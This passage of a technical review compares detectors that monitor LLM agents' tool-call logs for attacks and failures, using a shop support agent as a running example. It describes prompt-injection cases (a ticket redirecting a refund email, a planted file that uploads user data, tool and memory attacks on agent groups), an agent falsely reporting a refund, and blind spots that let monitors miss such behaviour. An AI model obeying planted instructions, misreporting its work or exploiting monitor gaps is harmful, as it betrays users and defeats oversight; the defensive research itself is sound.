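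Dietz and colleagues' detector, ContraLog, uses embeddings instead of a fixed list of entry types. It hides one message at a time and uses a network to predict that message's embedding from the surrounding messages. The anomaly score is 1 minus the similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings. This can detect a change in wording that a list of tool names would miss. But if the same message fills a whole sequence, the network can predict the hidden copy from its neighbours, even if that type of message never occurred in training. An agent that exported records four hundred times in a row could therefore receive a low anomaly score. To address this, ContraLog also measures each message's distance from the nearest one in a sample of the training data.

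### Levels, execution units and rules in TraceAegis

Agents often reorder harmless steps, and Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to tolerate this. It uses only the tools' names, inputs, outputs and order from gateway logs, and builds its baseline in three stages.

The method first sets each tool's level to the earliest position at which the tool appears in any benign session. It then goes through the sessions repeatedly, moving tools to earlier levels where the sessions require it, until nothing changes. In the clinic example, the agent first calls two preparatory tools, A1 and A2. In one benign session it then continues with orthopaedics followed by psychiatry, and in another it takes them in the reverse order. Each department comes third in one of these sessions, so both end up on level 3.

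Next, TraceAegis splits the sessions into execution units that each contain at most one tool from each level. Both clinic sessions yield the same two units, A1–A2–orthopaedics and A1–A2–psychiatry, so the order of the two departments no longer matters.

Finally, a language model writes a rule for each unit, stating the conditions under which the agent took the action. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain led there in another, the model writes two rules and merges them into {knee pain, arm pain} → orthopaedics. The merging prompt includes instructions to keep conditions found in most instances and drop outliers. This gives some protection against a few bad training sessions, but it can also remove a rare but legitimate reason for an action.

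When a new session arrives, TraceAegis splits it into units and checks whether each one occurred in training. If they all did, a language model compares the conditions in the session with the rules. For example, a session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second. The comparison is lenient, because two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items is similar, regardless of any extra items. TraceAegis labels each session normal or abnormal without giving a score, so an operator can't reduce alarms by raising a threshold.

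Assigning tools to levels can also discard an order that matters. At the shop, `send_email` usually comes third, straight after `look_up_account`, and `issue_refund` comes third in the other common kind of session. The two tools therefore share a level, and a refund session splits into one unit that ends with the refund and another that ends with the email. An agent that emailed "your refund is complete" without issuing the refund would pass the structure check.

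Contamination is also hard to undo. In TraceAegis, new sessions can add relations between tools but can't invalidate old ones. If one bad session introduces a harmful sequence, the structure check will accept that sequence until someone rebuilds the baseline without it.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one for clinic triage and one for company purchasing, and generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Of the abnormal sessions, 150 had a new and malicious order of calls, and 150 had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models working alone. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, which fit a test set of 300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions.

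| Language model | Clinic: F1 alone | Clinic: F1 with TraceAegis | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: F1 alone | Purchasing: F1 with TraceAegis | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 36% | 0.512 | 0.739 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 16% | 0.543 | 0.922 | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 9% | 0.846 | 0.906 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 8% | 0.648 | 0.936 | 6% |
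| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 3% | 0.842 | 0.932 | 7% |

(The false-alarm columns are for TraceAegis.) The baseline helped every model, especially where a model could not have inferred the company's procedures. For the 150 purchasing sessions with a familiar order of actions but wrong content, TraceAegis raised the number GPT-OSS-120B detected from 13 to 130. But the false-alarm rate varies widely between models. Half of the test sessions were also anomalous, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct at a company where anomalous sessions are rare.

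The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the clinic test. Without the levels, the rules described whole sessions, and one rule mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology. F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. This was worse than either model did alone, so bad rules were apparently more harmful than no rules.

Removing the rules lowered F1 less, to 0.892 and 0.908. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis without rules still found 276 of the 300 abnormal sessions, so it must have found at least 126 of the 150 with a familiar order of calls. This is a little odd, because a check of structure alone should treat those 150 sessions as normal. Something else probably led to their detection, perhaps their length, since they averaged 6.6 calls and the benign sessions averaged 4.7.

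Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for security vulnerabilities in code. The agent's workflow has five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. The company's red team, staff who attack their own systems to test them, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. In some sessions, the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings. In others, it ran a script that opened an outside connection where it should have used an ordinary web address. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 crafted sequence anomalies.

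Liu and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is recall, and they do not report the number or rate of false alarms. Recall alone is not enough to judge a detector, because one that flagged every session would have found all 140. They also report that TraceAegis identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses, again without saying how many harmless responses it flagged. The exercise does show that crafted attacks on a real workflow leave traces that TraceAegis can find, at least when the workflow is as fixed as this one.

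### Judging a whole session with Trajectory Guard

TraceAegis calls a language model for every check of meaning, which is slow. A faster approach is to convert each step into an embedding and train a small network on the results. *Trajectory Guard* shows why summarising a session by averaging its step embeddings fails. If one embedding in a session of n steps changes from s to s′, the average moves by only (s′ − s)/n. In a session of twenty steps, replacing an email with an export moves the average by a twentieth of the difference between their embeddings, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between sessions. The average also ignores the order of the steps. Three standard detectors that used such averages reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69.

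Comparing the task with the plan worked better. Training the embeddings to place a task close to its own list of steps raised F1 to about 0.82, but this version still ignored the order of the steps and transferred badly between different ways of writing them down.

The final model is a neural network in two parts. One part converts the embedding of the task into a vector of 128 numbers, v_t. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into a second vector of 128 numbers, v_s, and then tries to reconstruct the steps from it. Training minimises

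L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The contrastive loss is zero once a task is closer to its own steps than to those of another session by a margin of 1:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_s′) + 1),

where d is distance and v_s′ comes from another session in the same training batch. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstructed steps. For the support agent, an export in answer to a complaint about a double charge should lie far from its task. A refund before any lookup should be hard to reconstruct, because normal sessions don't contain that order. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.92 with both.

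The contrastive part may suit the shop less well than the test data, because it treats the steps of every other session in the batch as wrong for the task. Most of the shop's tickets lead to the same few calls, so in a batch of 16 the network would often learn to treat a good plan as wrong for the task.

*Trajectory Guard* trained a network on 5,752 normal sessions. GPT-5 created anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into other normal sessions, such as closing a music app halfway through a search for new songs. The threshold was the one that gave the best F1 on a validation set containing such anomalies, so the method needs examples of anomalies even though the network trains on normal sessions. On the synthetic test data, precision was 0.94, recall 0.91 and F1 0.92. About 5% of normal test sessions raised false alarms, if the calculation covered all 1,000 of them. Synthetic anomalies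 may be easier to detect than real ones.

The model takes 32 milliseconds per session on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. The language-model judges in the comparison took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. The most accurate of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95, slightly higher than the model's. A check that takes 32 milliseconds is fast enough that the shop could run it on a plan before the agent carries it out.

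Detection was less accurate on long sessions, with F1 falling from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more. The model compresses every session, whatever its length, into a vector of 128 numbers, so it reconstructs long but valid sessions badly and they may look anomalous. Precision fell on sessions of more than ten steps, so the extra errors include false alarms. An agent that handles complicated tickets would probably trigger more false alarms than one that handles simple refunds.

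The model's recall was 0.86 on 3,802 sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from groups of agents. Neither test set contained normal sessions, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The results also don't establish that the model recognised the faults, because both collections came from software it had never seen in training, and it might have flagged normal sessions from the same sources just as often.

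### Sixteen numbers per session

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, reduced each session to 16 features covering token counts, delays, the path through agents and tools (such as the numbers of total and distinct steps), the prompts and the model used. They collected sessions from a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and from a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. For the stock-market assistant, they ran 525 requests with every combination of three system prompt styles and three language models. This makes 4,725 sessions, which matches their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous sessions, though they give the total as 4,275. They collected 894 sessions from the writing assistant, of which 573 were anomalous.

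A session counted as anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. The rule about repeated calls is strict. A session would count as anomalous if the agent looked up two accounts belonging to the same shop customer.

| Method | Training data | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Normal and anomalous, with labels | 98.0% | 94.8% |
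| SVDD | Normal only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Isolation forest | Normal only | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| K-means | No labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. SVDD (support vector data description) draws a tight boundary around the normal sessions and flags whatever falls outside it. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags sessions that it can isolate in a few splits, and k-means is used to find small or sparse clusters. The shop could train SVDD on normal sessions alone, but would lose a few points of accuracy. Pathak and colleagues still used labelled anomalies to tune SVDD's settings.

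These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the labels can partly be worked out from the features. A session that calls a tool twice is anomalous under the labelling rule, and the repeated call shows up in the features as more steps than distinct steps. The counts of tools, agents, steps and distinct steps were the most influential features for both XGBoost and SVDD, so the detectors largely relearned the labelling rule.

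Accuracy also does not show the false-alarm rate. SVDD's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 12 of the 49 normal test sessions (24%) for the writing assistant and about 9 of 271 (3%) for the stock-market assistant. A false-alarm rate measured on one agent therefore does not reliably predict the rate on another, even with the same method and features.

SVDD missed 16 of the 438 anomalous test sessions from the stock-market assistant. XGBoost missed 13, all of which SVDD also missed. Sessions with loops or errors had high counts and were easy to find. The missed sessions tended to be short, with a wrong choice of agent or tool but no loop or error, so their features looked normal. More training data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because the features don't capture what makes these sessions anomalous.

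The method works much less well where failures rarely involve loops. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail runs, most failing agents stopped too early. A score based on repeated calls and transitions was above zero for only 27% of failing runs and 14% of successful ones. Its AUROC was 0.570, close to chance.

Sixteen summary numbers can show that a session is too long, slow, expensive or repetitive, as when the shop's agent looks up four hundred accounts for one ticket. They would miss a $38.50 refund sent to account 90271 instead of 90217, because the steps, tokens and delays would be the same as for a correct refund. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) likewise finds metadata alone insufficient for detecting attacks, and its detector reads the arguments and responses as well. Even with the arguments, a detector could not identify 90271 as the wrong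 account unless it also checked for a data-flow edge from the lookup to the refund.

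## Turning logs into graphs and scoring them

A sequence model represents the order of calls, but not where each call got its inputs. An interaction graph can represent both. Its nodes stand for agents, tools or tool calls, and its edges for messages, the order of calls or the flow of data.

### Two sessions with the same calls

Suppose a customer complains about a double charge, and the support agent handles the ticket in four tool calls. The last call sends an email with the refund number. In session A, the agent sends the email to the address in the customer's account record. In session B, it follows an instruction in the ticket to send the email to a different address.

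| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| **Nodes** | 1 `read_ticket`, 2 `look_up_account`, 3 `issue_refund`, 4 `send_email` | The same |
| **Order edges** | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | The same |
| **Data-flow edges** | 1→2 customer number | 1→2 customer number |
| | 2→3 account number | 2→3 account number |
| | 3→4 refund number | 3→4 refund number |
| | **2→4 email address** | **1→4 email address** |

A Markov chain gives both sessions the same score because their order edges are identical. Step and token counts are nearly the same, and a detector that reads the arguments finds a plausible email address in both sessions. Only the last edge shows that the address came from a different place in each session.

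The shop can score that edge by counting, as it did for transitions. If the address came from the account record in 990 of 1,000 past sessions and from the ticket in the other 10, the surprise is 0.01 bits for session A and 6.6 bits for session B. Session B exceeds the earlier threshold of 5 bits, so it sets off an alarm. But a customer who has lost access to her old mailbox might make the same request, and her session would have the same edges as session B and set off the same alarm.

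Drawing the edges by matching text is also harder than it looks in the table. Many customers sign their complaint with the address the shop has on file, so a program would find the address in both the ticket and the account record and draw an edge from each. An edge from the ticket would then mean little, and the sign of trouble would be a missing edge from the account record. The program would also miss data that the agent reformats, such as account 90217 written as 90-217.

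### Comparing permitted and actual interactions

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws two graphs of a group of agents. The static graph is built from the system's configuration and contains the interactions the design permits, such as which tools each agent may call. The dynamic graph contains what the agents did in a session, with message texts, tool arguments and times attached to its edges. If an agent calls a tool that the static graph doesn't connect it to, comparing the two graphs reveals the call without any training data. A learned baseline would need data from past sessions, but it could also detect a permitted interaction that rarely happens.

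The system checks the dynamic graph's nodes, edges and paths. The node check tests whether an agent or tool behaved according to its role, and the edge check looks for problems such as planted instructions in the messages and calls between nodes. Language models do much of this checking. The path check then compares chains of interactions with a library of known or suspected attack paths, because a chain can do harm even when each step looks acceptable.

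Before the agents start work, a language model reads the configuration and drafts a catalogue of normal and abnormal behaviour, which security experts then correct. He and colleagues decided against treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack because it would cause too many false alarms. When a session matches an attack path, the system repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the session to security staff.

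How much the graph helps depends on how the agents are organised. He and colleagues distinguish three layouts:

- **Round robin.** Agents work in a fixed order, so a deviation is easy to locate, but small errors can build up from one round to the next.
- **Central orchestrator.** One agent assigns tasks to the others as it sees fit. The path differs between sessions, and a bad decision by the orchestrator spreads to agents that then follow their instructions correctly.
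- **Central orchestrator with a shared ledger.** The agents also read and write common notes. A false entry may do nothing until a later round, so the graph has to include the notes and cover a longer period.

The evidence for SentinelAgent consists of two case studies. The first is an email assistant with three agents, which sort, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email posing as a routine notice from a personnel department asked the assistant to reply and to forward the message to a second address. The answering agent forwarded it with its link to a malicious website. As in session B, the recipient's address came from the text of the incoming message. In another attack, a stranger asked what the user was doing at that moment. The agent checked the user's calendar and told the stranger that he was having dinner with his wife.

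He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected both attacks. They also acknowledge that the attack paths coincide with benign ones, so the checks on message content and tool arguments must have distinguished the attacks from benign activity. Because of this overlap, the procedure, if followed literally, would match every ordinary automatic reply to an attack path, find nothing wrong with it and send it to security staff.

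The second case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft with an orchestrator and a shared ledger. A user asked it to open a text file. The file contained a message saying that its contents could be seen only by running it as a program. The agent that executes code warned that the program would connect to a remote server and asked for confirmation. The user confirmed, and the program uploaded a file from his home directory. According to He and colleagues, SentinelAgent traced the attack from the ambiguous request to the code's execution.

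These cases show that a graph can represent attacks of this kind and help explain them. But the researchers designed the attacks and report no false-alarm rate, precision or recall. They also note that detection depends on the quality of the policies, and that the language model inside SentinelAgent can make mistakes or be compromised by an attack.

### Graphs of operating-system events

Intrusion detection has a longer history of scoring graphs. A provenance graph shows where data came from and what happened to it, an idea that *Marlin* (2024) traces to the analysis of data lineage. In security, the nodes are processes, files and network connections, and the edges are timestamped events, such as a process reading a file. *PROVEX* (2025) describes how the methods developed. StreamSpot clustered graphs as events arrived, and Unicorn compared compact summaries of them. HOLMES used expert-written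 rules to connect related events. KAIROS replaced such rules with a graph neural network that learns how each process and file normally behaves over time.

A recent system called ANCHOR, which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, shows how the scoring works. ANCHOR divides the event stream into windows of 15 minutes. It describes each event by the types of the two things involved and by embeddings of their text attributes. A graph neural network, trained only on benign activity, then predicts the type of the event from its two ends. The anomaly score is the prediction loss,

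L(e) = −log p(r | u, v),

where u and v are the two ends of event e and r is its actual type. This is the same surprise as in the Markov chain, except that the probability now depends on what the two ends have been doing and what they are connected to. If a text editor normally reads and writes files, an event in which it runs a downloaded program gets a low probability and a high score.

Zheng and colleagues found that normal losses differ by event type. Reads are very common and the network predicts them well, whereas running a program is rarer and can produce a higher loss even when nothing is wrong. ANCHOR therefore compares each event with the normal range for its own type. The shop could do the same, so that a harmless export isn't scored against thousands of predictable emails.

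Researchers have reported nearly perfect accuracy for such detectors, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this hasn't led to wide adoption. They cite an industrial survey in which the effort of interpreting the output was a major obstacle. A detector that scores a whole graph doesn't show the analyst where to look, and one that scores individual nodes gives her a list of suspicious nodes without showing how they are connected. Orthrus, which reconstructs attack paths, reduces the nodes to inspect from thousands to between 41 and 123, but an analyst still has to work out what happened.

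Detection itself may not need such elaborate models. The study of the detector Velox compared many combinations of components and got its best average result on two standard datasets with a linear encoder, which multiplies its inputs by a table of learned weights. These inputs were embeddings of names and other attributes. The study concluded that detection "does not require modeling graph patterns".

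*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of evaluations in this field, found a complication in Velox's released code. When an item occurred in a batch of events both as a source and as a destination, the code changed its features x to

x̃ = (1 + 1/d) x,

where d is the number of times it occurred as a destination. A feature of 1.0 became 2.0 if d was 1 and 1.5 if d was 2. The encoder could therefore pick up how connected an item was, which is information from the graph. A corrected version remained competitive on one of the two datasets, so the case for simple detectors survives, though the original numbers overstate how far a detector can do without the graph.

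The datasets may also be part of the explanation. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds that most of the public datasets it audited offer limited evidence for comparing learned models. On some datasets, a detector can score well just by noticing new words. For example, it can flag an attacker's program because the program's name never occurred in training, while ignoring everything the program did.

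### Measuring what an agent's graph contributes

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Sultan Zavrak tested how much a graph helps detect attacks on agents. His detector covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Unlike most baselines discussed so far, it learns from labelled examples of benign and attacked sessions. It scores a session only after the session ends, so it could alert the shop to the email in session B but couldn't stop it.

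Each tool call is a node. A sequential edge joins each call to the next. A data-flow edge joins an earlier call to a later one if either of two conditions holds:

- The first 50 characters of the earlier response appear in the later arguments.
- One of the first five words of the earlier response has more than four characters and appears in the later arguments.

The program skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches. Extending the first condition to 500 characters didn't change the number of edges, so the second condition was the one limiting them. In effect, the program checks only the first five words of a response for data flow. In session B it would probably miss the edge from the ticket, because a planted address is more likely to come later in the text.

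Zavrak compared two kinds of features. The metadata features are the tool's name, the length of the response and a numerical hash of the arguments. The content features are two embeddings of 384 numbers each, one for the arguments and one for the response. Zavrak cut each text to 512 characters before embedding it.

A graph neural network then updates the features of each call over two layers:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(GNN⁽ˡ⁾(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, {hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ : j ∈ N(i)})).

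Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the representation of call i at layer l, N(i) is the set of calls joined to call i by an edge, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If a program had drawn the edges of the two support sessions correctly, the first layer would mix the account record into the representation of `send_email` in session A and the ticket into its representation in session B. The formula treats neighbours connected by sequential edges and data-flow edges alike. After the second layer, the detector takes the mean and maximum of each feature over all calls, and a small network turns these values into a verdict.

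The main dataset was RAS-Eval, with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. The attacks changed a tool's inputs, its outputs or, in 82% of cases, both. With metadata alone, the AUROC was only 0.640 and varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.106). The table gives the results with content features.

| Detector | Uses edges | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
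| GAT | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| GCN | Yes | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Small neural network | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

The first three are graph neural networks that combine neighbours in different ways. The other four receive only the mean and maximum of the embeddings, so their input leaves out the order of the calls and the flow of data. XGBoost still did much better than the best graph network, so the main signal was in the text.

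This seems to conflict with *Trajectory Guard*, which found that averaging the embeddings of steps hides a single bad step. The results probably differ because Zavrak's detectors also receive the maximum of each feature, which can preserve an extreme value from one call, and because they learn from labelled attacks. Most of the attacks also changed two texts at once.

Attacks that changed only the inputs were much harder to detect. In one run, GraphSAGE found 87% of attacks on both inputs and outputs, 82% on outputs alone and 37% on inputs alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding of the arguments. The shop's substituted email address is the same kind of attack, and a data-flow edge should help detect it. The low recall may reflect the narrow rule for drawing edges rather than a weakness of graphs in general, but Zavrak didn't test a broader way of matching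 words.

The strong results on RAS-Eval should also be read with some caution. The benign sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacked ones came from a single model, glm-4-flash. Zavrak checked that metadata couldn't identify that model, but the embeddings might still have encoded its style. On a second dataset, ATBench, where sessions were shorter and attacks subtler, GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.762 and a false-alarm rate of 26%. The best detector that didn't use edges, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784.

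Training on benign sessions first didn't help either. Zavrak trained a network to recognise altered copies of the same benign graph, with 20% of the features hidden and 20% of the edges removed, and then trained it further with labels. On RAS-Eval, this network's AUROC was 0.939 with all the labels, compared with 0.944 for a network trained only with labels. With 10% of the labels, the AUROCs were 0.686 and 0.800. Both versions needed labelled attacks, so these results don't show how well a detector trained on normal graphs alone would do.

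### How random splits inflate results

For those results, Zavrak split the data by task, with 70% of tasks for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so the detector was never trained on a test task. He then repeated the experiment with a random split of sessions, which allows the same task to appear in both the training and test data.

| Features (GAT network) | AUROC with new tasks | AUROC with random split | Difference |
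|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

Much of the good performance of metadata-based detection on a random split comes from memorising tasks. Each task uses its own few tools, so a detector can identify the task from them and predict labels from how that task's sessions were labelled in training. Hashing the arguments probably makes this easier, because identical arguments always produce the same number.

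At the shop, a detector might learn that tickets about a certain product were usually fraudulent during the training period. It would do well on a random test set of similar tickets but fail when the swindlers moved to another product. Testing it on whole types of ticket kept out of the training set would reveal this problem before the shop relied on the detector.

### Who acted after whom, and who relied on whom

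A graph with many edges can still add little information. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) separates execution edges, which show who acted after whom, from dependency edges, which link a step to an earlier one it relied on. In Zhao's example, a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the booking fails because it relied on the old price, even though every step happened in the right order.

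Execution edges are easy to build because any log records the order of steps. Dependency edges take more work, and Zhao grades each one by the evidence for it. An edge is observed if the log records the access, declared if the developers added special logging for it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. Even an observed edge shows only that two steps accessed the same data, not that the second relied on the first.

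If a graph links each step to every earlier step, on the grounds that a language model usually receives the whole history, its dependency edges show only the length of the session. A session of n steps always has n(n − 1)/2 such edges, so both support sessions would have six, as would any other session of four steps.

Zhao tested whether observed dependency edges help to predict that a run will fail. (The study doesn't deal with attacks.) The data were 3,114 runs from six collections. The baseline, run size, consists of the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao added four features of the dependency graph, where n is the number of steps:

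- density, the number of edges divided by n;
- depth, the length of the longest chain of edges divided by n;
- blast, the largest number of later steps that rely on one step, divided by n;
- audit, the largest number of earlier steps that one step relies on, divided by n.

Session A has four data-flow edges, and its longest chain has three edges (1→2→3→4). Two steps rely on `look_up_account`, and `send_email` relies on two earlier steps. Its features are therefore 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. In session B, two steps rely on `read_ticket` instead, but all four features are the same. The features describe the shape of the graph, so they don't capture which step the address came from, which is where the two sessions differ.

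Zhao's main test makes a similar substitution. It compares the real edges with rewired ones, where each step relies on the same number of earlier steps, but chosen at random. Session B is one possible rewiring of session A. Zhao preregistered the prediction that the real edges would do better. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure.

| Collection | Run size | Run size and real edges | Run size and rewired edges |
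|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (database tasks) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench (database tasks) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| AgentRewardBench (web tasks) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

The real edges improved on run size in three collections, but the rewired edges did about as well. After correction for multiple tests, none of the six differences was significant. Knowing how many earlier steps each step relied on seems to have been enough, at least with these features. As Zhao notes, this rewiring can't change density or audit, so the test could detect only part of what real edges might contribute.

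The improvements over run size were also fragile. SWE-agent's 600 runs come from only 35 tasks, and its gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011 when Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. Zavrak found the same problem in a different kind of prediction. SWE-Gym's gain of 0.142 disappeared when the baseline could also use the logarithm and reciprocal of the number of steps, so much of what the graph had seemed to add was a curved relationship between length and failure.

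Graph neural networks had no advantage over these simple features. When Zhao trained and tested on the same collection, three networks had average AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.71, against 0.72 for the simple features plus run size. The difference was larger when Zhao trained on five collections and tested on the sixth. The simple features averaged 0.639 and never fell below 0.553. Every network had a lower average, and the worst single network result was 0.234.

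Zhao suggests that networks that pool all their nodes tend to learn run size. This is risky because the relationship between size and failure can reverse, as it did slightly between Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail agents. Run size alone, trained on the other five collections, had an AUROC of 0.359 on SWE-Gym, so it ranked failed runs below successful ones more often than not. However, Zhao didn't tune the networks, and the comparison can't show why they transferred badly. In the networks' favour, the two that Zhao tested with rewired edges did better with the real edges in 11 of 12 comparisons, though this rewiring preserved only the total number of edges, which makes it a weaker test.

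### When a graph is worth building

When a single agent makes four calls in a row, the order edges form a chain that adds nothing to the list of calls. If the log lacks arguments and results, the shop can't draw reliable data-flow edges. A graph isn't worth building in either case. If the shop has labelled attacks and full text, Zavrak's results support starting with pooled embeddings and XGBoost, which are also simpler to build and run.

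A few data-flow edges are worth adding where the source of a value determines whether an action is acceptable. At the shop, these values are the email recipient, the account that gets a refund and perhaps the amount. The program needs to search the whole tool result for them, not just the first five words. It should store which field each edge carries and which tool supplied it, because a detector that uses only the shape of the graph can't separate sessions A and B. The program can then score each edge with the simple counts above, without a graph neural network.

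If the shop still wants to try a graph network, it should compare the network with a detector that uses the same text but no edges, and with one that uses rewired edges. If the network can't beat both on new types of ticket, it isn't benefiting from information about where the data came from.

The case for graphs is stronger in investigation. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to trace an incident in four steps. An investigator finds a suspicious point, follows the edges backward to its causes, follows them forward to its effects, and checks permissions and other attributes along the path. For session B, she would start at `send_email`, follow the address back to the ticket, and look for anything else the ticket influenced. Li and colleagues tested the method on four attack scenarios, which show how the tracing works but are too few to estimate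 how often it fails.

Graphs help most with groups of agents, particularly when the agents share notes. Suppose one agent copies a planted instruction from a ticket into the shop's case notes on Monday, and another reads the notes on Thursday and emails a customer's details to a stranger. The two sessions have separate logs, and each may contain a normal sequence of calls. A graph that includes the case notes as a node connects Thursday's email to Monday's ticket. Graphs also let us compare agents that have the same role.

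## Finding the deviating agent in a group

Suppose the shop gives each disputed refund to four agents that do the same job. Each agent reads the ticket, writes an opinion, and revises it after reading the others' opinions. After a few rounds of revision, the majority decides. If an attacker takes control of one agent, that agent can persuade the others with plausible arguments, so the shop needs to find it quickly.

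Detectors for this task treat the group as an interaction graph, with a node for each agent and an edge from each agent to every agent that reads its messages. After each round, the detector gives every agent an anomaly score. It flags the agents with the highest scores and cuts their outgoing edges, so the other agents no longer read their messages.

The usual test has eight agents, three of them compromised. The researchers arrange the agents in a chain, a tree, a star (where everyone communicates through a central agent) or at random, and use three main kinds of attack:

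- **Prompt injection.** The agent's instructions tell it to argue for a wrong answer.
- **Tool attack.** Planted text in a tool's result leads the agent to call a tool on the attacker's behalf.
- **Memory attack.** False records in the agent's memory lead it to a wrong conclusion, which it passes on.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. This includes mistakes the attack did not cause, so even a perfect defence would not reduce the rate to zero.

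### Two ways of scoring an agent

One approach is to compress the graph, rebuild it and see which agents come out wrong. Ding, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, DOMINANT, for networks in general. A graph neural network compresses each node's features and links into a short code. One decoder then rebuilds the features from the code, and another rebuilds the links. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the score of node i as

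r(i) = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖ + α ‖âᵢ − aᵢ‖,

where xᵢ holds the node's features, aᵢ its links, x̂ᵢ and âᵢ are the rebuilt versions, and α sets the weight of the links. Normal nodes tend to resemble their neighbours, which makes them easier to rebuild.

The other approach measures disagreement directly. The score is the negative of an agent's average similarity to the group,

s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where N is the number of agents and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Some methods compare an agent only with its neighbours in the graph.

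Suppose each of the shop's four opinions has an embedding of two numbers. Agents A, B and C propose refunding the duplicate payment, and their embeddings are all (1, 0). Agent D proposes sending the money to a new account, and its embedding is (0, 1). All four agents read each other's messages. Suppose a crude network rebuilds every embedding as the group average, (0.75, 0.25).

| Agent | Opinion | Reconstruction error | Disagreement score |
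|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.75 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1.06 | −0.25 |

Agent D has the highest score in both columns. The links add nothing to its reconstruction error because all four agents have the same links. This problem is common in groups of agents, where the engineers decide who talks to whom and an attack changes only what an agent writes. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more generally that DOMINANT and similar methods train the network on a generic goal, reconstruction, which does not directly teach it to separate normal nodes from anomalous ones.

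### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard avoids having to assume what an anomaly looks like, because it learns from labelled examples of compromised agents. Each node carries an embedding of what the agent has written so far, and each edge an embedding of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network combines these and outputs pᵢ, the probability that agent i is compromised. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

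L = −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

averaged over agents and rounds, where yᵢ is 1 for a compromised agent and 0 for an honest one.

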